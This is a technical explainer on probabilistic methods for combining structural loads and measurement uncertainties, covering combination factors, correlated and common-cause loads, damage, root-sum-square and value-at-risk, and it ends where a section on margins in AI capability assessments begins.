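The older method requires a member about 5% stronger. Caprani and Khan argue that this matters little for new structures, where extra strength costs little, but more for ageing bridges, where an overcautious calculation can make a sound bridge appear inadequate. Railway bridges are a good example because they carry wind, trains, braking forces and the sideways push of the wheels on the rails, all of which vary in time.

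The error of 0.09 is the smallest possible for this member. The member's strength is the same in all three load cases, so if the worst case just meets the target, the other two must exceed it. The closed-form solution reaches this limit because Caprani and Khan tested the factors on the same member they used to derive them.

A code has to use the same factors for thousands of different members, but the formula subtracts the same absolute amount from every accompanying load, so its factors change with the proportions of the loads. In the example, a load with a design value below 0.126 would get a negative factor. The conflict between load cases therefore also arises between members.

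### Calibration for a whole code

Committees deal with this by choosing a set of typical members and looking for the factors that bring β as close as possible to the target on average. They minimise the sum

Σ w_i (β_i − β_t)²

where β_i is the reliability index of member i, β_t is the target and w_i is the weight given to that type of member.

Köhler and Sørensen propose calibrating the factors in two steps. The committee first calibrates the partial factors for permanent load, snow, wind and floor load, using members with only one variable load. It then keeps these factors fixed and calibrates ψ0 using members with two variable loads. This way, ψ0 does not have to make up for partial factors that are too low or too high.

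The second step requires a model of how the loads coincide, and there is little data for building one. Köhler and Sørensen note, in discussing the effects of climate change, that insufficient and inconsistent data had prevented any specific analysis of load combinations. Records of yearly maxima are not enough, because they do not include how much snow was on the roof during each storm.

### The argument for adding loads in full

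Tuomo Poutanen of Tampere University in Finland rejects combination factors altogether. *Combination of permanent and variable loads* (Poutanen, Pursiainen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two identical short columns side by side, one carrying a permanent load and the other a variable load. Each load is normally distributed over 50 years, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each column has a strength of exactly 1.35, so β is 3.5 for both.

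Poutanen and colleagues then join the two columns into one with a strength of 2.7. They conclude that the joined column must also have a β of 3.5 under a design load of 2.7. If the loads are treated as independent, however, a design load of 2.495 is enough to give a β of 3.5. They describe the difference of about 0.2 as load that has "vanished", in conflict with the laws of statics.

The strength of the joined column is 2.7, but statics does not determine how likely the total load is to reach that value. Each separate column fails if its own load exceeds 1.35, which has a probability of about 2 in 10,000. The joined column fails only if the sum exceeds 2.7. Because its two halves share the total, an overload from one source no longer causes failure if the other load is near its mean. The probability of failure falls to about 4 in 10 million, or a β of 4.95. Poutanen and colleagues calculate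 the same β but treat it as an error in the independent method, when it is the extra safety that comes from designing for more load than the target requires.

Poutanen (2026) argues in *Deterministic Structural Design* that the effects of independent loads must be added without any reduction. If one load produces an effect e1 and another produces e2, the total is e1 + e2. Reducing either because the other is present would contradict the assumption that they are independent.

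The effects of the loads on the beam add up at every moment, and the combination factor changes only the value that the engineer designs for. As in the pulse model, the total load that has a 0.4% chance of being exceeded is smaller than the sum of the two loads that each have a 0.4% chance. Full addition would be exact only if the loads always rose and fell together. Poutanen defines full addition as adding the loads "as if they were fully correlated", which contradicts independence.

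Poutanen's argument that the loads must be correlated because their sum cannot exceed the resistance is also weak. It implies that when one load is high the other must be low, but a full floor does not make a storm weaker. The sum can exceed the resistance, in which case the structure fails, and the calculation is meant to find how often this happens.

The Eurocode target applies to each member separately, so it is unaffected by the other argument, that one variable load, such as a heavy snowfall, strikes many structures at once, including the heaviest. This makes it more likely that at least one roof in a region will fail, but a heavy roof is no more likely than a light one to receive a heavy snowfall.

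Poutanen's criticism of the reliability of the Eurocodes has more support. Poutanen calculates that for variable loads the current factors reach a β of only about 3.2 over 50 years instead of 3.8, so the failure probability is about 7 in 10,000 instead of 7 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues also found that wind and snow need partial factors well above 1.5. The proposal would also simplify design, because without combination factors the engineer would not have to check each variable load as the leading one. Poutanen estimates that this and removing the alternative load expressions would cut the calculation work by more than half.

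Removing the combination factors would not correct the low reliability, though, because they have no effect on a member with a single variable load. The small office beam from the previous section would have to resist 33.0 kNm instead of 30.0 kNm, but the same beam with no wind load would still have to resist only 25.5 kNm.

Poutanen also proposes a separate change that does address the problem, which is to give each material different factors for permanent and variable loads. For steel under a highly variable load, the combined factor would rise from 1.5 to 1.8. The estimated savings of about €6 billion a year in Europe come from this change, because it removes surplus strength elsewhere, especially in concrete. Poutanen finds a similar surplus, about 12% on average, whether the calculation treats the loads as independent or adds them in full. Code writers could therefore adopt the new material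 factors and keep ψ0.

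## When extreme loads come together

The pulse model, the formula for ψ0 and the usual form of Turkstra's rule all assume that loads are independent and that a structure is as strong after a severe load as before it. Either assumption can fail. A hurricane can bring extreme wind, high waves and a storm surge (a temporary rise in sea level) to an offshore platform within hours, and an earthquake can crack the columns of a building that must later withstand a winter storm.

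Two independent loads, each with a 2% chance of reaching an extreme value in any year, have a 0.04% chance of both doing so in the same year. If the loads are correlated, so that half the years with an extreme of one also have an extreme of the other, the chance is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, which is 25 times higher. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one year with both extremes is about 40% for the correlated loads, compared with 2% for the independent ones.

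Even the factor of 25 is too low, because independent extremes in the same year usually occur at different times. If each lasts a day, the load coincidence formula gives the chance that they overlap as 0.02 × 0.02 × 2/365 a year, or about 1 in 460,000. Extremes from the same storm usually do overlap, so the chance of both at once stays close to 1%.

Load records are usually too short to show whether extremes tend to occur together. Even if half of the extremes coincide, 50 years of observations have about a 60% chance of containing no joint extreme. Engineers therefore have to consider what causes the loads as well as how often each one occurs.

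### Loads with a common cause

Wen and Pearce (1981), in *Stochastic Models for Dependent Load Processes*, extended the load coincidence method to loads that share a cause. In their model, parent events such as storms occur at random, at an average rate p. Each parent event produces load A with probability P_A after a random delay, which averages a_A, and load B with probability P_B after a delay that averages a_B. Either load can also arise from other causes. If the loads are short and the delays follow exponential distributions, the two loads coincide at the rate

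λ_AB ≈ [λ_A λ_B + p P_A P_B / (a_A + a_B)] × (μ_A + μ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are the total rates of the two loads and μ_A and μ_B their average durations. If either load never comes from the parent event, the second term in the square brackets is zero and the formula is the one for independent loads.

In Wen and Pearce's example, a parent event occurs once a year on average and always produces both loads. Each load lasts about 53 minutes and begins, on average, 9 hours after the parent event. Independent loads with the same rates and durations would coincide once in 5,000 years. With the common cause, they coincide once in 10 years, 500 times as often. Even if one load typically arrives after 9 hours and the other after 18, with less variation in both delays, they coincide about once in 26 years.

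Three loads of this kind coincide once in 100 years, compared with once in 33 million years if they were independent. Adding the third load makes a coincidence only about ten times rarer when the loads share a parent event, compared with thousands of times rarer when they are independent. The earlier finding that full addition becomes more wasteful as the number of loads grows therefore does not apply to loads from a single storm.

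The factor of 500 is the average time between parent events (one year) divided by the sum of the two average delays (0.002 years). The factor is much smaller when parent events are frequent and delays are long. Wen and Pearce also simulated loads that occur four times a year, last nearly two days and start an average of one week after the parent event.

| Share of each load's occurrences that come from the parent event | Coincidences a year, formula | Coincidences a year, simulation |
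|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | – |
| Half | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| All | 0.890 | 0.895 |

Here the common cause makes coincidences two to six times as frequent. All these rates and delays are assumed, not measured from real storms, so the examples show how large the effect can be but not its size at a given site.

The coincidence rate also counts loads of any size. A severe storm usually makes both the wind and the waves severe, so their sizes are correlated too. Wen and Pearce isolated this effect by modelling loads that arrive at independent times. The table uses their model to give the chance that two coinciding loads, each with a mean of 10 kNm and a standard deviation of 3 kNm, together exceed a given level.

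| Total exceeds | Independent sizes | Correlation of 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kNm | 0.92% | 4.4% | 5 |
| 35 kNm | 0.020% | 0.52% | 25 |
| 40 kNm | 0.00012% | 0.031% | 260 |

Correlation matters most at the rare levels that codes guard against. Pearce and Wen later found the same pattern for loads that make a structure vibrate. Correlation between the loads' sizes raised the chance of exceeding a high level by a factor of up to 65. The effect was negligible for very rare and brief loads, which hardly ever coincided because their arrival times were independent.

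If a storm makes the loads arrive together and makes them large together, the two effects multiply. For the 53-minute loads, the chance that the total exceeds 35 kNm at some time in 50 years rises from about 2 in a million to 2.6%. A combination factor derived for independent loads would then be far too low. For example, the multiplier of 0.4 in the formula for ψ0 should be about 0.95 for two equally uncertain normal loads with a correlation of 0.9.

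Loads from a common cause also act together for longer. Two independent loads that each last about 9 hours overlap for 4.4 hours on average when they coincide. In one of Wen and Pearce's cases, where the loads follow their common cause within about two hours, the average overlap is 8.1 hours. A longer overlap gives a vibrating structure more time to reach a high peak.

### Correlation within one load

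Successive values of a single load can also be correlated, and long storms tend to be stronger than short ones. Wen and Pearce found that these effects matter much less than dependence between loads.

Coincidences are more dangerous when longer loads also tend to be larger, because a longer load is more likely to overlap with another. Even so, this link no more than about doubled the chance of exceeding a very high level in the examples studied. For vibrating structures, Pearce and Wen put the increase at a factor of 1.3 with a correlation of 0.99.

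Clustering of loads, as when aftershocks follow an earthquake, lowers the chance that the lifetime maximum exceeds a moderate level but hardly changes the chance that it exceeds a high one. Correlation between successive loads has the same effect, and in Pearce and Wen's results, correlations below 0.9 made no visible difference. The pulse model's assumption that successive pulses are independent is therefore usually harmless, but its assumption that different loads are independent is not.

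### Loads that trigger other loads

An earthquake can break gas pipes and start a fire. JCSS's *Probabilistic Model Code* (2001) advises engineers to estimate the probability that a fire starts, given an earthquake, and then the probability that the building collapses, given both. The second estimate has to allow for broken sprinklers and structural damage. Engineers still have to check the earthquake and the fire separately.

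Pearce and Wen applied the load coincidence method to a boiling water reactor, a type of nuclear reactor in which safety valves release excess steam pressure. The release shakes the structure. The valves open from time to time in normal operation, but an earthquake can also open them. If A is the earthquake and B the release, the coincidence rate is

λ_AB = λ_A λ_B (μ_A + μ_B) + λ_A P μ_A / (μ_A + μ_D)

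Here λ_B counts only releases not caused by an earthquake, P is the probability that an earthquake opens the valves, and μ_D is the average delay before they open. The fraction μ_A / (μ_A + μ_D) is the chance that they open before the shaking ends.

Suppose an earthquake occurs once in 100 years and lasts 30 seconds, and the valves open ten times a year for one second. The two would coincide by chance about once in 10 million years. But if an earthquake has a 50% chance of opening the valves, with an average delay of 10 seconds, they would coincide about once in 270 years.

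A trigger may also cause more than one load. Pearce and Wen cite Stevenson (1980), who argued against assuming that an earthquake breaks only one pipe in a nuclear plant. Engineers design the pipes to resist earthquakes, so an earthquake strong enough to break one could well break several.

The formula counts only loads that overlap in time. A fire often grows after the shaking has stopped, so the formula would count few coincidences even if most earthquakes caused fires.

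### Loads that exclude each other

Some loads make each other less likely. Vehicles on a bridge increase the wind load because they give the wind a larger area to push against, but drivers stay off bridges in a severe storm. A calculation that treats wind and traffic as independent is therefore conservative. JCSS suggests describing the traffic by its distribution at each wind speed. For road bridges, the Eurocodes limit the wind force that engineers combine with heavy traffic.

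Snow and wind are harder to classify. Wind can blow snow off a roof, which makes the combination less severe than the sum of the two loads. On some buildings, though, it piles the snow up in one place, greatly increasing the load there. JCSS points out that this physical interaction would exist even if snowfall and wind speed were statistically independent, which they are not.

Positive dependence between two loads is harmful when they push in the same direction but helps when they oppose each other. For example, if wet weather raises both the groundwater and the canal beside the wall that Cotoarbă and colleagues studied, the dangerous combination of high groundwater and a low canal is less common than it would be if the two levels were independent.

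### Loads that share a season

Snow and winter storms would coincide more often than loads spread over the whole year, even if neither affected the other. Suppose two loads occur only in the same three months. Within those months, each is four times as frequent as its yearly average, so coincidences are 16 times as frequent. Those months are only a quarter of the year, so over the whole year the two loads coincide four times as often as they would if they were spread evenly through it.

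This is a small increase compared with the factor of 500 for a common cause, and the engineer can allow for it with a separate winter calculation like Ditlevsen and Madsen's. However, that calculation assumes that the loads are independent within the season. In a blizzard, the same weather system brings both snow and wind, so the engineer should treat them as loads with a common cause.

### Turkstra's rule for dependent loads

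If the loads are dependent, the point-in-time value that Turkstra's rule uses for an accompanying load is too low. For example, the wind during the highest wave in 50 years is stronger than usual. JCSS recommends choosing one load as the leading one and describing the timing and size of the other given the leading load.

For normally distributed loads, the average value of an accompanying load when the leading load is k standard deviations above its mean is

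(mean) + ρ × k × (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the accompanying load and ρ is the correlation between the two loads. Suppose that waves bend the leg of a platform with a mean moment of 20 meganewton-metres (MNm) and a standard deviation of 10. Wind adds a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Each load peaks three standard deviations above its mean, at 50 MNm for the waves and 22 MNm for the wind. The table gives the total with the waves leading, which is the worse case.

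| Correlation | Accompanying wind | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 MNm | 60.0 MNm |
| 0.7 | 18.4 MNm | 68.4 MNm |
| 1 | 22.0 MNm | 72.0 MNm |

With no correlation, this is Turkstra's original rule, and with perfect correlation it is full addition. The rule still underestimates the largest total, but by less when the loads are correlated. If the total also peaks three standard deviations above its mean, the largest total is 62.3 MNm for a correlation of zero and 69.3 MNm for 0.7, so the error falls from 3.7% to 1.4%.

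Næss and Røyset showed in *Estimation of Extremes of Combination of Stochastic Load Effects by Turkstra's Rule* (1999) that the rule can account for dependence between load effects. They note that the American Petroleum Institute had already adopted a version of Turkstra's rule in one of its recommended practices. In *Approximations for extremes of combinations of stochastic load effects* (1999), they showed that root-sum-square can also account for dependence, and tested both methods numerically. Their *Extensions of Turkstra's rule* appeared in *Structural Safety* in 2000.

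Codes often avoid the calculation by deciding in advance which loads belong together. The Eurocode for traffic on bridges, EN 1991-2, puts vehicle weight, braking forces and the sideways forces on curves into groups, because the same vehicles cause all of them. The engineer treats each group as one variable load when combining it with wind or temperature. The single-source principle in the second-generation Eurocodes follows similar reasoning, as does JCSS's advice to treat loads of the same nature, such as those on different floors of a building, as parts of one load.

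Offshore standards such as ISO 19901-1 set joint criteria for the weather. The engineer may add the 100-year wave, wind and current in full, combine the 100-year wave with the wind and current that accompany it, or look for the conditions that together produce the 100-year load on the platform. The first option is the simplest and needs no information on how the three coincide. The other two require simultaneous records or simulated storms, but they can account for a common cause without treating all three extremes as simultaneous. Storm surge also matters because it raises the level at which the waves strike.

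JCSS leaves most other cases to the engineer. It warns that such interactions may matter greatly to a structure's reliability, but says it gives little or no guidance on them.

### Non-linear response and damage

The effects of separate loads can be added only if the structure is linear, meaning that the effect of one load does not depend on the others. A slender column is a simple example of a structure that is not linear. Wind pushes the column sideways, and the weight on top then bends it further because the weight no longer acts along the centre line. Engineers commonly approximate the total moment by dividing the wind moment by 1 − N/N_cr, where N is the vertical load and N_cr is the load at which the column would buckle.

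If wind alone causes a moment of 40 kNm and the permanent load is 20% of the buckling load, the moment becomes 50 kNm. If snow raises the vertical load to 30%, the moment becomes 57 kNm, even though snow alone would hardly bend a straight column. Adding the separate moments would miss this increase. For an eight-storey concrete frame under floor loads, Li and Chen found that linear and non-linear calculations gave considerably different distributions of the largest bending moment over 10, 50 and 100 years.

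Damage also makes the order of the loads matter. For the same frame, which also faced an earthquake once in 500 years on average, Li and Chen estimated a 6.8% chance that members fail within 50 years but only a 0.35% chance of collapse. Most of the damaged buildings therefore remain standing, and the next severe load acts on a weaker structure than the engineer designed.

Li and Chen simulated this for a 249 m high cooling tower. They generated random histories of typhoons and earthquakes and calculated the tower's response with a model that includes damage to the concrete. The table gives the probability that the tower survives.

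| Years in service | Typhoons alone | Typhoons and earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| 40 | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| 50 | 97.4% | 91.7% |

Over 50 years, the failure probability rises from 2.6% to 8.3%. In one history, the tower withstood 16 typhoons and an earthquake in year 30. Two more typhoons, with peak winds of 48.6 and 38.3 metres per second, then brought it down in year 32. The earthquake and the final storms were about two years apart, so a method that counts only simultaneous loads would not have combined them.

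Damage from earlier loads may not explain the whole increase, because the comparison does not include earthquakes alone. Some towers might have collapsed in the earthquake even without any typhoons. Both failure probabilities are also far above the Eurocode target of about 7 in 100,000 for a single member, so the comparison between them is more informative than their absolute values.

A second example gives clearer evidence that loads leave lasting damage. Li and Chen simulated a railway bridge in China with a design life of 100 years. Under trains alone, its probability of survival is 99.7% after 100 years, 85% after 140 years and 9% after 160 years. If the bridge has survived until then, its risk of failing in the next 20 years rises from almost zero during the first 80 years to 89% at year 140, whereas a bridge that kept its original strength would face about the same risk in every 20-year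 period. With earthquakes included, the probability of survival after 100 years is only 46%, though this comparison again does not distinguish lasting earthquake damage from immediate collapse.

According to Pearce and Wen, the American load standard of 1982 left out the combination of wind and earthquakes because the two are unlikely to be severe at the same time. That reasoning is sound for an undamaged structure, but it does not cover a storm that arrives after an earthquake and before anyone has repaired the damage. The length of that interval depends on how soon the owner inspects the structure.

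## Combining unknown quantities that do not vary in time

Wind, snow and floor loads change during the life of a structure, but engineers also have to add up fixed quantities whose exact values they do not know. Suppose an engineer surveys an old office building whose drawings are lost, and estimates that the weight of the floor causes a bending moment of 100 kNm in one of the beams. The estimate may be wrong because of errors in the measured slab thickness, the assumed concrete density and the assumed weight of the floor finishes. Each error stays the same for as long as the building stands.

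The engineer could add the full allowances for the three errors or use a smaller total. The smaller total can be justified, but not by the argument that extremes seldom coincide in time.

### Two reasons for reducing a sum

Loads that vary in time peak at different moments. *Estimation of Structural Reliability under Combined Loads* (Shinozuka, Kako and colleagues, 1983) gives an extreme example, the concrete containment of a nuclear reactor, which must resist earthquakes and the pressure of hydrogen burning after a pipe break. In the paper's model, an earthquake occurs about once in 67 years and lasts 10 seconds, while a hydrogen burn occurs once in 100,000 years and lasts 10 minutes.

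If the burn and an earthquake happened at once, the chance that the steel would yield or the concrete would crush was 42%, compared with 17% for the burn alone and 0.12% for an earthquake alone. But the expected number of coincidences in 40 years was about 1 in 9 billion, so the combination contributed almost nothing to the total failure probability of 0.08%. This estimate assumes that earthquakes do not break pipes.

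Unlike loads, errors in an estimate do not vary in time. If the concrete is weaker and the pressure of a burn is higher than the model assumes, both errors are present whenever a burn occurs. Shinozuka and colleagues recognised that their model's parameters were uncertain, but lacked the time and resources to include this uncertainty in the calculation.

The total allowance for several fixed errors can still be less than the sum of their separate allowances if the errors are independent, because they are seldom all large and in the same direction. A slab that is thicker than measured is no more likely to be made of dense concrete. If three independent errors each have a 5% chance of exceeding their allowances, the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

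Fluctuating loads have more chances to coincide in 100 years than in 50. A longer reference period doesn't make fixed errors more likely to add up badly, because they don't change, but if they do add up badly, the beam carries the extra load for its whole life. The formula for ψ0 includes one reduction for independence and another for repeated changes.

### Root-sum-square

The usual way to combine independent errors is root-sum-square, which also gave the standard deviation of the office beam's safety margin. For three errors with standard deviations u₁, u₂ and u₃, the total has a standard deviation of

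u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

The errors do not have to follow normal distributions for this to hold.

Laboratories use the same formula to report how uncertain their measurements are. The standard reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) represents eight international organisations for science and standards. Its general formula covers any result that depends on several uncertain quantities:

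u² = Σ cᵢ² uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ uᵢ uⱼ rᵢⱼ

The second sum includes each pair of quantities once. The coefficient cᵢ is the change in the result when quantity i changes by one unit, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in quantities i and j. When the result is a simple total, every c is 1. If the errors are also uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and the formula becomes root-sum-square. If every correlation is instead 1, u is the sum of the standard deviations, as in full addition.

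Correlation can also reduce the uncertainty. Suppose an engineer uses one badly zeroed gauge to measure the height of a beam before and after loading it. The deflection is the difference between the two readings, so their coefficients are 1 and −1 and the shared error cancels.

Large errors dominate a root-sum-square. For errors with standard deviations of 20, 5 and 5 kNm, the total has a standard deviation of 21.2 kNm. Eliminating both smaller errors would lower this only to 20, whereas halving the largest would lower it to 12.2.

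The slab has only one thickness, so the 5% in the old building describes what the engineer knows about it. If engineers assessed many buildings equally well, the error would exceed its allowance in about 5% of them. JCGM treats probability as a degree of belief, which a person could express through the bets they would accept. Some traditional treatments of measurement reserve probability for events that can be repeated many times, so they do not apply it to a fixed error.

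### Three errors, each with its own allowance

Suppose the three errors in the weight of the old floor are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 kNm. The engineer sets each allowance at the 95th percentile, the value that the error has a 95% probability of staying below. This is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, or 8.2 kNm.

Adding the three allowances in full gives 24.7 kNm, and combining them by root-sum-square gives 14.2 kNm. The total error has a standard deviation of √(3 × 5²) = 8.66 kNm. It has a 0.2% chance of exceeding the full sum, which is 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and a 5% chance of exceeding the root-sum-square value, which is 1.645 standard deviations above it.

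Root-sum-square thus gives the total the same protection as each part. Full addition gives more protection, by an amount that depends on how many errors the engineer lists. With ten equal errors, each with an allowance that covers 95% of cases, the chance of exceeding the full sum would be about 1 in 10 million.

Even with three errors, the 0.2% chance that the total exceeds 24.7 kNm is about 18 times the chance that all three exceed their allowances. One very large error can push the total past 24.7 kNm while the other two stay within their allowances.

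The next table shows how these results change if every pair of errors has the same correlation. The last column is the allowance that would keep the chance at 5%.

| Correlation | Chance of exceeding full addition (24.7 kNm) | Chance of exceeding root-sum-square (14.2 kNm) | Allowance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% | 14.2 kNm |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 9% | 17.4 kNm |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 12% | 20.1 kNm |
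| 1 | 5% | 17% | 24.7 kNm |

If the quantities are perfectly correlated, adding them in full gives exactly the intended 5% risk, while combining them by root-sum-square gives more than three times that risk.

Correlation often arises because several measurements depend on the same instrument. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. Any error in the standard's value causes the same error in all ten calibrated values, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Root-sum-square would wrongly give 0.32 ohms.

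Root-sum-square can be almost as inaccurate when the correlation is weaker. Suppose that comparing each resistor with the standard adds an independent uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. The errors in any two resistors then have a correlation of only 0.5. Root-sum-square, applied to the ten resistors as if they were independent, gives 0.45 ohms. The correct method, which JCGM recommends, separates the shared part from the independent parts. The standard contributes 1 ohm and the ten comparisons together contribute 0.32 ohms. These two contributions are independent, so their root-sum-square is 1.05 ohms. The standard contributes more because its shared error grows in proportion to the number of resistors, while the independent errors partly cancel.

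JCGM allows laboratories to treat a correlation as insignificant when they have too little information to estimate it. This suits JCGM's aim of giving a realistic value of the uncertainty rather than a "safe" one. But it is a poor rule for setting a safety allowance, because an engineer who knew nothing about the correlation between the three errors could use it to choose 14.2 kNm and face a risk of up to 17%.

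### Bias and spread

Root-sum-square works because errors of unknown direction partly cancel. A known bias cannot cancel this way, so JCGM tells laboratories to correct the result for every significant bias they know of and to combine only the remaining uncertainties.

Suppose the engineer discovers that the thickness gauge reads low, so the true moment is on average 10 kNm higher than the estimate. The best estimate then becomes 110 kNm. If the three other errors are independent, their allowance of 14.2 kNm brings the total to 124.2 kNm.

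An engineer who instead treated the 10 kNm as a fourth allowance would calculate √(14.2² + 10²) = 17.4 kNm and use a total of 117.4 kNm. The true moment would have about a 20% chance of exceeding this total, rather than the intended 5%. Simply adding the 10 kNm to the allowance would give the right upper limit of 124.2 kNm, but JCGM advises against including a known bias in the stated uncertainty. Anyone who later used the estimate of 100 kNm in another calculation would be using a figure known to be too low.

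The correction is usually uncertain too, and its uncertainty belongs in the root-sum-square. If the correction of 10 kNm has a standard deviation of 3 kNm, the combined standard deviation rises from 8.66 to 9.17 kNm and the allowance rises from 14.2 to 15.1 kNm.

Taking more readings does not remove an unknown bias. Suppose a gauge has an unknown fixed offset, equivalent to a standard deviation of 3 kNm, and single readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6 kNm. The combined standard deviation is 6.7 kNm for one reading, 4.2 kNm for the average of four and 3.1 kNm for the average of 100. Only a different gauge, or a check against a known thickness, can reduce the remaining 3 kNm.

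Some errors go in only one direction. JCGM describes a chemist who adds a liquid until a signal shows the reaction is complete, and who always adds slightly too much. If the excess is equally likely to be any value between zero and C, its average is C/2 and its standard deviation is C/√12. The chemist should subtract the average from the result and put only the standard deviation into the root-sum-square.

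The same applies to a floor that may have gained extra finishes over the years. If these add anything from 0 to 12 kNm with equal probability, the engineer should raise the estimate by 6 kNm and combine a standard deviation of 3.5 kNm with the others. The total allowance is then 21.3 kNm. Combining the 95th percentile of the extra moment, 11.4 kNm, with the other allowances by root-sum-square would give only 18.2 kNm, which the true moment would exceed nearly 10% of the time. A one-sided error has a bias as well as a spread, and the bias has to be added in full.

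### Percentiles and standard deviations

The root-sum-square formula combines standard deviations. JCGM notes that it also works for percentiles if all the errors are normal, because a given percentile is then the same multiple of the standard deviation for every error. For other distributions, the combined allowance does not have the intended probability.

The error is sometimes small. Suppose three independent errors are each equally likely to take any value between −10 and +10 kNm. The 95th percentile of each is 9 kNm, and root-sum-square gives 15.6 kNm. The total has a 6.2% probability of exceeding this, instead of 5%. Combining the standard deviations first and multiplying the result by 1.645 gives 16.4 kNm and a probability of 5.2%. The second method is closer because the sum of several independent errors of similar size tends towards a normal distribution, even if the errors themselves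 are not normal.

An engineer who knows only the maximum error must convert it to a standard deviation before using the formula. For a limit of ±9 kNm, the standard deviation is 5.2 kNm if all values within the limits are equally likely, 3.7 kNm if the distribution is triangular, and 3.0 kNm if the error is normally distributed and the limits cover 99.73% of cases. JCGM suggests the triangular distribution as a compromise when there is little information.

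The multiplier of 1.645, unlike these conversions, depends on how much protection the engineer wants. JCGM lets users enlarge the combined uncertainty to meet their needs, but asks them to start from a realistic value and state the multiplier. If each contributor adds a hidden margin, nobody can tell how much protection the total contains.

### When full addition is too small

For the normal errors in the table, the chance of exceeding the full sum is at most 5%, whatever the correlation. Full addition is a safe upper limit for standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a total can never be larger than the sum of the separate standard deviations. It is not always safe for allowances based on percentiles.

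Suppose the old building may have two hidden defects: a second layer of concrete beneath the floor finish and a brick wall inside a partition that looks light. Each independently has a 4% chance of being present and would add 30 kNm.

Each defect has a 96% chance of being absent, so its 95th-percentile allowance is zero, and full addition of the two allowances also gives zero. But the chance that at least one defect is present is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. Because this exceeds 5%, the two together need an allowance of 30 kNm.

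| Number of possible defects | Full addition of 95% allowances | Chance of at least one | Allowance needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.8% | 30 kNm |
| 5 | 0 | 18% | 30 kNm |
| 10 | 0 | 34% | 60 kNm |

The root-sum-square of the allowances is also zero. Using means and standard deviations gives a better allowance, but it is still too small. For two defects, the mean is 2.4 kNm and the standard deviation is 8.3 kNm, so the allowance is 2.4 + 1.645 × 8.3 = 16.1 kNm. A single defect adds 30 kNm, so the chance of exceeding the allowance is still 7.8%. The multiplier of 1.645 does not apply here because the total from two rare defects is far from normally distributed.

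The effect of correlation is also reversed. If the same builder caused both defects, so that they always occurred together, the chance of any defect would be 4% and the 95% allowance would be zero. Full addition would then be exact, as it is for perfectly correlated normal errors. Independence makes a large total less likely when the errors are normal, but here it spreads the same defects over more buildings and pushes the share affected above 5%. Even with full correlation, however, 4% of buildings would carry an extra 60 kNm.

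The same problem arises in finance, where banks commonly measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a small stated probability. Value-at-risk is a percentile, like the allowances above. Wikipedia's *Coherent risk measure* illustrates the problem with two bonds from different issuers, each with a 4% chance of default within a year.

*Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) traces the criticism of value-at-risk to Artzner and colleagues (1999), who argued that a good risk measure should be subadditive, meaning that the risk of a total is never greater than the sum of the separate risks, because "a merger does not create extra risk". Value-at-risk can break this rule.

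In the example in Daníelsson and colleagues, two independent assets each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but each also has a 0.9% chance of a shock that loses a further 10. Hlubinka and Vitali (2017) work out the sum in *Counterexample to prove that the Value-at-Risk is not subadditive*. At the 99% level, each asset alone needs an allowance of 3.09, because the probability of its shock is just below 1%. Adding these allowances gives 6.18, but the total loss needs an allowance of 9.8. The chance that the total loss exceeds 6.18 is about 1.8%, nearly twice the intended 1%.

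A stricter level removes the problem in this example. At 99.5%, the allowance for each asset includes the shock and rises to about 9.9. Full addition then gives 19.7, well above the 10.8 needed for the total. A percentile allowance is therefore most misleading when the chance of a jump is slightly smaller than the chance of exceedance the engineer accepts. Structural codes do not rely on such an allowance for accidental loads such as explosions.

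Daníelsson and colleagues nevertheless defend value-at-risk, because they found that it is subadditive for most assets at the levels used in practice. They considered heavy-tailed losses, for which the chance of exceeding a large loss x falls in proportion to x^(−α). A lower tail index α means more frequent extreme losses. For two independent losses of this kind, the allowance for the total, far out in the tail, is about 2^(1/α) times the allowance for one, whereas full addition always gives twice that allowance.

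| Tail index α | Allowance needed for two, relative to one | Compared with full addition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 37% lower |
| 1 | 2 | the same |
| 0.5 | 4 | twice as high |

Full addition is cautious for most financial assets, because their α is between 3 and 5. It fails only when α is below 1, which means extreme losses are so frequent that the average loss is infinite. Daníelsson and colleagues name exceptions that resemble the hidden defects, such as a fixed exchange rate that rarely changes but may collapse, or a risky bond that either pays in full or defaults.

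One alternative is expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes instead of the point where they begin. For one hidden defect, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% with an extra 30 kNm and another 1% with nothing extra, so the average is 24 kNm. Full addition for two defects gives 48 kNm, while the expected shortfall of the total is 31 kNm. Full addition of expected shortfalls is never less than the expected shortfall of the total. Daníelsson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that such measures were little used, partly because they are harder to check against later losses.

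Expected shortfall requires even more knowledge of the tail than a percentile does, because the engineer must also know how large the worst cases are. JCGM warns that intervals of 99% or higher are especially difficult to justify because so little is usually known about the tails. Rare jumps, for example, are easy to miss. An engineer who inspected 30 similar buildings would have a 29% chance of finding no case of a defect that occurs in 4% of them, and a 76% chance if it occurs in 0.9%. A sample without the defect would show only the ordinary variation, so its standard deviation would leave out the jump.

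## The allowances used in AI capability assessments

AI developers also have to leave a margin for quantities they cannot measure exactly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how developers test their most advanced models for abilities that could threaten public safety. The tests mostly concern three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that the model does on its own.

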